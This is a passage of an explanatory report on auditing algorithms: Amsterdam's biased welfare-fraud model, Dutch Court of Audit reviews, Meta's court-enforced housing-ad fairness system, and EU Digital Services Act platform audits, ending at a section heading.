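To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants' cases and more to Western applicants' cases when the application had deserved investigation. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved it. This weakened the link between a high score and characteristics common among non-Western applicants.

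On past applications, the correction almost eliminated the gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and between Western and non-Western nationalities. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But men remained at a disadvantage, and the differences between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. Parents had already received more wrongful flags than other applicants, and that gap widened. The city missed this because its bias analysis had not looked at parenthood, and Lighthouse found it later.

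### The reviewers and the Participation Council

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The data protection officer was part of the city government and Deloitte was a paid contractor, so neither review was a third-party audit. Smart Check's public record, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, also lists assessments of the system's effects on privacy and human rights.

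In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022, the council advised them to stop. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, that the public had too little control over it, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city responded by dropping some variables, including age, but continued the experiment.

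The council gave this advice two months before the city's analysts found bias in the model's first version, so its objections did not depend on that result, and equal error rates across groups would not have answered them. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, wanted to know whether the model would help or harm her. She and other advocates thought that welfare recipients had more pressing problems, such as the cost of living, constant paperwork and the city's distrust of them. A right to contest the model's decisions might not have changed their minds either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

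The officials started from a system that already harmed people. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that a fruitless investigation can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people". Applicants who receive too much money must also pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts more than catching fraudsters. The 3% figure therefore doesn't fully answer the officials, because the model was also meant to find mistakes that lead to debt. It does show that the city would have to score many people to find a few fraudulent claims.

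Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, or those in certain postcodes. He also doubted that it was right for a government to judge citizens by predictions based on other people's past behaviour. Elected city councillors had little say, since officials told them about the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to start.

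### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model in 2023, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The model was still biased, but in the opposite direction.

| | Group with more wrongful flags, by nationality | Group with more wrongful flags, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
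| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

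The journalists' account of the model's performance is better supported than the city's, because they published the underlying figures and the city's page contains none. The comparison with caseworkers is still imperfect. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's. But MIT Technology Review describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model.

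"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias, because the pilot was so small. Suppose it covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 14% of the women and 11.5% of the men, making women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted to continue for about another year, which would have made the figures more reliable but exposed more applicants to a model that might be biased.

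### Why the bias changed direction

Nobody has established the cause. Chance may have contributed, and so may the difference between the training cases and ordinary applicants. Suppose a score of 0.56 was an accurate probability for training data in which half the cases deserved investigation, but only 7% of new applications deserved it. Multiplying the odds of 0.56/0.44 by 0.07/0.93 gives a probability of about 9% that a new application with that score deserved investigation. With the cutoff unchanged, the model would flag many people whose applications were probably fine.

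Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low and the city could easily have raised it. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not necessarily have removed the differences between groups.

The correction could account for some of those differences. Reweighting offsets a bias by an amount that suits the data at hand, but doesn't remove its cause. That amount may no longer be right the next year, because the applicants, the economy and the benefit rules can all change. As a simplified example, suppose the first model scored non-Dutch applicants 0.05 too high on past applications and the correction lowered their scores by 0.05. If the model would have scored the next year's non-Dutch applicants only 0.02 too high, the same correction would leave their scores 0.03 too low, and Dutch applicants would receive more than their share of wrongful flags.

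A bias test on past data is therefore useful for rejecting a model but is weak evidence for approving one, especially after a correction based on similar data. Amsterdam had already used a safer method when it tried the first version on recent applications without consequences for applicants. Lighthouse's account mentions no such trial between the reweighting and the live pilot. Running one on applications that arrived after the correction might have revealed the reversal before it affected anyone.

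The Algorithm Register also still presents results from before the pilot. It marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects applications better than staff do. A citizen who consults the register to find out how the experiment went would be misled.

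### Whether the testing worked

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. On one reading, the audit served its purpose. The city decided in advance what to measure and tested the model in real use, and an official with the power to stop it did so after fewer than 1,600 applications. Few of the audits in New York had a comparable effect.

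The city also had other reasons to stop. De Zwart had formally advised it to do so earlier that month, and Groot Wassink later said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm. After the childcare scandal, a Dutch politician had good reason to fear such criticism. A city under no outside scrutiny might have kept the model despite the same test results.

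The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 to reach this decision, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Councillor Elisabeth IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. The Participation Council had already recommended abandoning the model in March 2022, before most of the testing. Testing provided evidence that the council's advice could not, showing that the model failed by the officials' own standards. Bodaar, who had supported the project, now rules out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

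The city then went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, describes the existing safeguards, including a check of every decision by a second person and a training course on working without prejudice. Neither measures whether caseworkers still wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Complaints would not reveal this either, because applicants cannot see how caseworkers treat everyone else, and the city had recorded only four complaints since 2020 whose subject line mentioned discrimination.

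The journalists could check the city's figures because officials were unusually cooperative. Amsterdam handed over the model and its documentation, but European privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. Auditors elsewhere could use the same arrangement, but they would have to trust the organization they are auditing. The city could have altered the totals, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse saw no sign of manipulation, and the totals largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports.

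### State auditors

National governments already have auditors who hold legal powers and don't need to win clients. The Dutch one is the Court of Audit, which checks public spending and reports to parliament. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in a journal for state auditors, explains that these auditors had few guidelines for judging whether a government uses algorithms responsibly. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) therefore wrote its own framework, covering governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls such as access and back-ups, and ethics.

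The following year the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the framework to nine algorithms in current use, chosen mainly for their effect on citizens and level of risk. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three met all the basic requirements. Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecast where and when crime was likely. The office responsible for identity documents could not verify for itself that purchased software judged passport photos correctly, which could lead to discrimination.

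These audits mostly tested whether an organisation had its algorithm under control. The auditors did not have to measure error rates for each group, as Amsterdam did, so they could examine very different systems and find problems that a bias test would not detect, such as missing contracts. But good controls do not guarantee a good model, and Smart Check failed even though Amsterdam relied on the Court's framework when building it. The Court had also advised agencies to check for bias during both design and use, and the check during use exposed the problem in Amsterdam.

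The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) had mixed effects. The state secretary for digitisation promised immediate action, but the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying and could only urge the responsible minister to intervene. The Court also warned that switching off an algorithm carries risks. When the agency that pays state pensions stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

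In 2024 the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) counted 433 AI systems that the national government was using or had tested. Officials had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the public register, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The Court pointed out that agencies have an incentive not to classify a system as high-risk, because this lets them avoid the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act. In February 2026 justice ministry inspectors also reported errors in algorithms that the probation service used to judge whether offenders would reoffend (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026).

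In May 2026 the Court published an audit of iTrechter, police software that searches data from number-plate cameras and other sensors for patterns of suspicious behaviour. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) reports that the police had at least partly controlled most of the 48 risks checked. A prosecutor must approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had not carried out the legally required privacy assessment. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains the Court's answers to parliament, adds that about half of the profiles it examined lacked an explicit explanation of why the police needed the personal data. The police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral criterion singles out one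 group.

The Court also found that the police do not monitor what iTrechter's alerts lead to, so nobody knows how many alerts officers follow up or how many of those produce a result. Without these records, neither the police nor the Court can calculate how often the software leads officers to stop innocent drivers, or whether those stops affect some groups more than others.

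## Meta's housing advertisements: an audit tied to a court order

The US Justice Department sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on 21 June 2022 over discrimination in housing advertisements and announced a settlement the same day. Meta had to change how it delivers these ads, and an outside reviewer checked every four months whether the change was large enough to meet set targets. A federal judge could enforce those targets, whereas the Dutch Court of Audit could only urge ministers to act on its findings.

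### The complaint

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an ad, such as adults within 25 miles of Atlanta. Meta's software then selects which of those people see it. Early criticism concerned the advertiser's choice. ProPublica revealed in 2016 that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. In 2019 the company settled with rights groups and restricted such options. But according to Claims Journal (2022), the Justice Department said the settlement did not address the software's selection.

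The 2022 complaint covered both stages. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the department alleged that Meta encouraged advertisers to target people by protected traits and offered a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing audience, partly by those traits. It also alleged that the delivery software selected viewers partly by those traits. This was the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. Meta denied wrongdoing, and because the parties settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

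Delivery can become skewed even if the advertiser targets everyone. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, its software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's value in the auction:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

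The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose a landlord bids $10, and ignore the quality score. If the software predicts a 2% chance of a click from one person and 1% from another, the ad is worth $0.20 for the first and $0.10 for the second. If a rival ad is worth $0.15 for each of them, only the first person sees the landlord's ad. If predicted click rates differ between Black and white users, the ad may reach mostly one group, even though the landlord wanted to reach both.

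### Testing delivery from outside

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues were the first to separate the software's effect on who sees an ad from the advertiser's. They ran pairs of ads with the same targeting, compared who saw them, and found that delivery was skewed by gender and race. Later studies found skews in ads for jobs and education that may break anti-discrimination law. Researchers can run these tests from an ordinary advertiser's account, without Meta's cooperation.

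Imana and colleagues adapted the method to test delivery with and without the correction that Meta introduced after the settlement. They used North Carolina's public voter records to build lists of 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Because Meta does not tell advertisers viewers' race, the researchers composed the lists so that they could infer it from viewers' locations.

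The researchers used six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran each ad in pairs, for 24 hours on a budget of $20, once labeled as a housing ad, which switches the correction on, and once without the label. They avoided real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to label those. They tested each ad three times for race and three times for gender, which made 36 pairs.

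Without the correction, the hair-product ad, which the researchers expected to skew towards Black women, went to an audience that was 60% to 65% Black. If delivery had been even, the figure would have been about 42% rather than half, probably because Meta could match fewer of the Black voters to accounts. In all 18 tests for race, the racial makeup of the uncorrected ads' audience differed from the estimated baseline by more than 10 percentage points. Gender skews were much smaller, under 5 points in 15 of 18 tests. The experiment shows that the software can skew delivery to a balanced audience, but it can't show how far the software had skewed housing ads before 2022, because none of the ads tested offered housing.

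### The Variance Reduction System

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads, keep its limits on targeting and develop a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make ad delivery more even. It left the numerical targets for later negotiation. If the parties failed to agree on them, the settlement would lapse and both sides would return to their earlier legal positions, so Meta risked a revived lawsuit by refusing targets. After a short extension, they agreed on 9 January 2023. That day, Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that it had launched the VRS for US housing ads.

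The VRS compares two distributions of impressions, where an impression is one display of an ad to one person. The baseline comes from the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time. If an eligible audience has 50 men and 50 women but the women saw three times as many ads, the baseline is 75% female. The system then measures how the ad's own impressions divide among the groups:

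Variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |baseline share − actual share|

The result is the smallest share of impressions that would have to go to a different group for the two distributions to match. In this invented example, an ad for a flat receives 2,000 impressions, and the VRS begins to correct the ad's delivery after the first 500.

| Group | Baseline | First 500 impressions | All 2,000 impressions |
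|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 8% | 17% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| White | 50% | 62% | 53% |
| Other | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Variance | | 14% | 4% |

Before the correction, the differences are 12, 2, 12 and 2 points, and half their sum is 14%. At the end they are 3, 1, 3 and 1, which gives 4%. The system can't undo the first 500 impressions, but it delivered the other 1,500 almost exactly in line with the baseline, which diluted the early skew.

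The VRS does this by changing the advertiser's bid. In the auction example, multiplying the bid by 1.6 for the second person would raise the ad's value from $0.10 to $0.16, enough to beat the rival ad. The software chooses the adjustment using a numerical summary of the viewer's data and the latest variance measurement. It does not receive any individual's race or sex, and advertisers never learn how it changed their bids.

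### Targets and results

The targets set the share of housing ads that had to stay within a variance of 10% and of 5%, and rose in stages until the end of 2023. Meta reported its results every four months, and the consultancy Guidehouse verified them. The table shows the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, from Guidehouse's first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), and its fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

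| Variance limit | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Target, May–August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

In both periods, Meta also met the separate targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. The targets still allowed uneven delivery. In mid-2024, about one in seven of the larger ads had a variance above 10% by estimated race.

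Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it. The Justice Department had to consent to the choice, and the judge would have chosen the reviewer if the two sides could not agree. Classified by its contract with Meta, Guidehouse would be a second-party auditor, although the settlement calls it an independent third party. Its job was much narrower than the yearly audits that EU law requires of the largest online platforms.

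In both reports, Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's to the decimal. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the underlying counts, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad. To test the method, Guidehouse invented a set of users and ads and had Meta process them 30 times. One ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% because of the random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy, even though the ad's audience never changed. On average, the noise made delivery look worse, cutting the share of invented ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%, so it is unlikely to explain why Meta passed. Guidehouse did not place its own test ads, which Imana and colleagues recommend as an independent check on a company's reported numbers.

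### What gave the checks force

Publicity had not been enough to make Facebook fix its ad delivery. ProPublica reports that it and other researchers showed for years that problems persisted, even as Facebook promised fixes. The companies named in *Gender Shades* had a commercial reason to improve products that misread faces, but Meta had less reason to change software that shows ads to the people it predicts are most likely to click.

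The $115,054 fine was not a serious threat either, though it was the highest the Fair Housing Act allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case. The pressure came from a legal claim that the government could pursue and from targets that made a failure easy to prove. New York's hiring law, by contrast, has no pass mark, so a bad audit result does not violate it. If Meta missed a target once, it had to explain the cause and the remedy. After two misses in a row, the parties could begin a dispute procedure that ended with the judge, who could impose "any remedy authorized by law or equity". The docket lists no such dispute up to November 2025, so nobody knows how severe a remedy would have been.

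The best evidence that the legal duty mattered is a comparison with job and credit ads, which it did not cover. Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to those ads in 2023, without the court-backed targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label. With the housing label, its audience was 43% to 44% Black, close to the estimated baseline. With a job or credit label, it was 55% to 60% Black, not far below the 60% to 65% measured without correction. The comparison covers one ad and three audiences, but the company and the stated technology were the same in each case.

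### What the targets left out

The VRS measured only two of the seven protected traits named in the complaint, sex and race. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the US non-profit Upturn, adds that the VRS did not address combinations of traits. Suppose the baseline audience for an ad is one quarter each Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If Black women and white men each receive 5% of the impressions and the other two groups receive 45% each, the audience is still half Black and half female. Both variances are therefore zero, even though Black women hardly see the ad. Ebadolahi also wants such systems to cover ads for other opportunities, including insurance, education and health care.

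Meta does not record users' race, so it had to estimate it from surnames and postcodes. It assigned a user to a group if the estimated probability was above 50%. For example, it would count everyone with an estimated 55% chance of being Black as Black, and would be wrong for 45 in every 100 of them. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to this threshold but accepted it as standard practice.

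A separate problem is that counting impressions can hide a difference in how many men and women an ad reaches. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, half its impressions go to women, so its variance is zero against an evenly split baseline. Imana and colleagues would count the people reached instead.

They also object that an ad with 1,000 impressions counted as much towards the targets as one with a million. Using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, they calculate that the 19% of ads allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race could account for 79% of all impressions if Meta let the largest ads fail. They do not show that Meta did this, but the reviewer could have checked by comparing the sizes of the ads that met the limit with those that did not.

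None of the targets covered housing outcomes, and Guidehouse did not examine whether more Black families applied for flats, obtained mortgages or moved to different neighbourhoods. Distributing ads more evenly could help, but a landlord can still reject everyone who responds, and the compliance reports would not show it.

### Who paid for the correction

In the 36 paired tests, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the VRS, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.0% more. Advertisers therefore paid for much of the correction, and some users lost the chance to see an ad. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less often than before. Researchers call this "levelling down", because delivery becomes more equal without any group gaining.

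These figures come from small ads, and the two versions ran on separate audiences, so competition from other advertisers may have differed between them. The researchers also estimated the baseline by averaging the corrected ads, so some of those ads' closeness to the baseline results from the method. The results on reach and cost do not depend on that estimate. The researchers also tested an alternative, budget-splitting, which reached more people in every group than the VRS did and cost less. This suggests that the loss resulted from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairness.

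### The end of the agreement

The agreement expired on 27 June 2026 after four years, ending the outside review, Meta's duty to run the VRS, and the judge's authority to enforce the terms. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports, the latest from October 2024, although the schedule called for about five more. The settlement required Guidehouse to send its findings to Meta and the department but did not require it to publish them, so the gap does not show that Meta missed a target.

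Meta does not appear to have announced whether it still uses the VRS. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company policies, recorded on 9 July 2026 that US housing advertisers still had to label their ads and accept restricted targeting. Those rules limit advertisers' choices but do not correct uneven delivery. Researchers could check whether Meta still corrects it by running the paired ads again.

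The Justice Department had promised not to sue over the same allegations during the settlement's term. It gave up only the claims it had when the settlement took effect in 2022, so it could bring a new case over later conduct. Such a case seems unlikely to rely on disparate impact, given the federal memo of June 2026 against using that theory in employment law.

In August 2026 Meta accepted another court-enforced audit, in settlements over teenagers' use of social media. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor will have access to company data, systems, records and staff, whereas Guidehouse mainly had totals. The auditor will report to a committee of state attorneys general, and the public will receive summaries. Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but according to EPIC, a US privacy group, the audits last only five. After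 that, the states will have to find violations without an auditor.

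## The EU's yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The settlement with Meta covered one type of advertisement and lasted four years. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a much broader audit of the largest online platforms every year, with no end date. Auditors check dozens of duties, from handling complaints to limiting risks to society. Few of these duties have a numerical limit like the settlement's 10% variance limit. For example, a platform must answer certain complaints "without undue delay", and someone has to decide how long that is.

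### The rules

The duty applies to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against these services, decides which ones qualify. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, classifying ChatGPT as a search engine. The first audit period for a newly added service starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. ChatGPT's first audit may therefore not be complete until December 2027.

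Under Article 37 of the Act, each company hires and pays its own auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. The company must check that the auditor is independent and has the necessary expertise, including in algorithms. The auditor may not sell the company related consulting in the year before or after the audit, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company under the Act for more than ten years in a row.

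The company must give the auditor access to its data, including personal data, and to its algorithms, test environments, staff and premises, which is far more than black-box access. The company must not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The conclusion must carry "reasonable" assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. An auditor who cannot reach that level must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

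The first audit of X, formerly Twitter, covered the year to 23 August 2024, and the consultancy FTI Consulting completed its report on 27 August. Companies have one month to respond to an auditor's recommendations, and X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) followed on 27 September. Companies must publish both documents within three months of receiving the audit, so the public might first read about conduct in August 2023 about fifteen months later.

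A company can refuse an auditor's recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures. A negative audit opinion carries no penalty by itself. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains, but the Commission has to establish the breach itself.

### A feed without profiling

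One thing auditors check is the recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what a user sees. On the largest platforms, most of these systems use profiling, meaning they predict a user's interests from personal data such as past clicks. Article 38 of the Act requires these platforms to offer at least one option without profiling. In a complaint against Meta, the German civil-rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) explains that Article 27 also requires a "directly and easily accessible" way for users to change their choice at any time.

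The accounting firm EY audited Facebook in the first round of audits. According to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), EY set its criteria by copying the wording of each DSA article into its report and adding Meta's definition of a vague term where Meta had one. Its contract with Meta stated that EY would not give legal interpretations, so EY did not have to decide whether a recommendation option without profiling complies if the user's choice doesn't last.

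The published reports give little detail about the evidence. EY mentions inspections but does not list the devices, dummy accounts or sequences of clicks that its staff tried. In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the recommender system's documentation and code and found that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. This inspection is useful evidence that the description was accurate, but it cannot show whether users can find the alternative feed and keep it selected.

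EY did find one fault in how Facebook offered the option. According to Meta (2024), Facebook Dating users could not turn off recommendations based on their activity, and EY recorded this as an exception to compliance. Meta replied that it had fixed the problem in February 2024.

Campaigners' more basic complaint was that the option without profiling on Facebook and Instagram did not stay selected. Holznagel found that EY had not raised this as a problem. In May 2026 the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two investigations into whether manipulative design keeps people from choosing such a feed. Its announcement, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), describes this as a concern, not yet a finding.

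FTI's audit of X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), is more specific about the same duty. It records an option without profiling for every recommender system except the one for conversations. X added the missing option too late for FTI to test it properly. FTI called the control for choosing a feed easily accessible, but told X to make it clearer how to activate the options without profiling.

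### The results so far

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of reports, which companies published in late 2024 and late 2025. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it is partly describing its own work.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
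| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Most platforms fail overall because a negative conclusion on one duty is enough to fail the whole audit. FTI's report on X lists 78 duties under the Act. If a platform had a 6% chance of failing each duty independently, it would pass them all less than 1% of the time. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide to how serious a platform's failings are.

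The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. In 2024, between 13% and 25% of the conclusions on each duty about recommender systems were negative, and in 2025 none were. Negative conclusions about deceptive design fell from about 26% to 5%. But auditors failed 43% of platforms on telling users what had happened to their reports of illegal content, up from 15%. Wikipedia, the only platform with no negative conclusions in 2024, had the highest share of them in 2025.

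The percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, which may explain some of the overall improvement. Auditors often reached no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. The second round also included four new platforms, so the two rounds did not cover quite the same group.

In the third round, some reports were still missing on 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that FTI had again rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. The company refuses to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected that argument, but the company has kept its policy after two negative conclusions in a row.

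### X's audit and the Commission's fine

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches. FTI had examined the same areas more than a year earlier.

| Duty | FTI's audit, August 2024 | Commission's decision, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid deceptive design | X had no established process for finding manipulative design | The paid blue checkmark deceived users |
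| Keep a public archive of advertisements | X complied, though searching could be easier and some information was in the wrong category | The archive was not transparent enough and access was unreliable |
| Give researchers access to public data | X complied | X obstructed access |

When X published the audit, FTI's conclusion on researchers' access already contradicted the Commission's preliminary findings, as Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* pointed out. FTI and the Commission agreed that X had a problem with deceptive design, but FTI criticises X's procedures in its summary, not the checkmark. The checkmark suggested a verified identity when X had not confirmed who held the account, according to *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from the Polish regulator UKE.

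FTI and the Commission disagreed partly over how usable X's advertising archive had to be. FTI warned that the archive might be impractical to search but treated this as room for improvement, whereas the Commission treated poor access as a breach because it kept researchers and civil-society groups from examining the advertisements. FTI also had less evidence than the law intended. It reported that it collected less in some areas because X considered information commercially or legally privileged.

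FTI had already criticised X's handling of systemic risks, which the Commission was still investigating when it issued the fine. Systemic risks are risks to society at large, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children. Platforms must assess them under Article 34 and reduce them under Article 35. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on these duties. For instance, X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and FTI objected that X had considered only how this policy reduces risk, not how it might add to it.

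X accepted some of FTI's recommendations. It fixed a faulty route to its reporting forms and agreed to publish the grounds for users' complaints. It refused to change how it enforces its rules on accounts with many followers, arguing that context matters. It also rejected the recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

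X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, which gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating. KPMG counts no negative conclusion on any single duty in BDO's audit, although the overall opinion was negative because of the investigations. A reader who compared only the counts might think that X had fixed its problems, but BDO reached no conclusion on the duties on which FTI had failed X. Changing auditors is not improper in itself, and Albert notes that some other EU audit rules require it.

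After the fine, X had 90 working days to remedy the breaches concerning advertisements and researchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Tech Policy Press' *What X’s Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* reports that the Commission accepted X's plan for researchers' access after clarifying what X must do. A board of national regulators had called the plan "overall inadequate to address the infringement". X has six months to carry out the plan, and an external auditor will check the result. This audit will be narrower than the yearly ones and will test specific promises.

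### Duties under investigation

BDO was following advice from the European Contact Group, an association of accounting firms that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group says auditors should often withhold a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. In the first round, EY did so on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG on six of TikTok's.

KPMG, the first auditor of the Chinese online marketplace AliExpress, withheld conclusions on systemic-risk duties because of an investigation. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The audit gave shoppers and regulators no independent judgment on whether AliExpress was controlling this risk, although it didn't reach a wrong conclusion.

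Other cases are still open. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding against TikTok in November. Both companies can still contest the findings. The Commission can also act without an audit. Temu, another Chinese marketplace, had not yet published one when the Commission accused it of failing to tackle illegal products (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

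The auditors say they withhold conclusions because the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The regulation gives this practice some support, since it allows an auditor to reach no conclusion when the evidence is insufficient.

Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 exempts a duty from audit because it is under investigation. EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the obstacle. Someone else might always hold contrary evidence, but the regulation requires high assurance rather than certainty. It also requires auditors to do more testing when outside evidence, such as an official report, points to a problem, and Holznagel would count the opening of an investigation as such evidence. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether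 it accepts the auditors' practice.

### Who sets the standard

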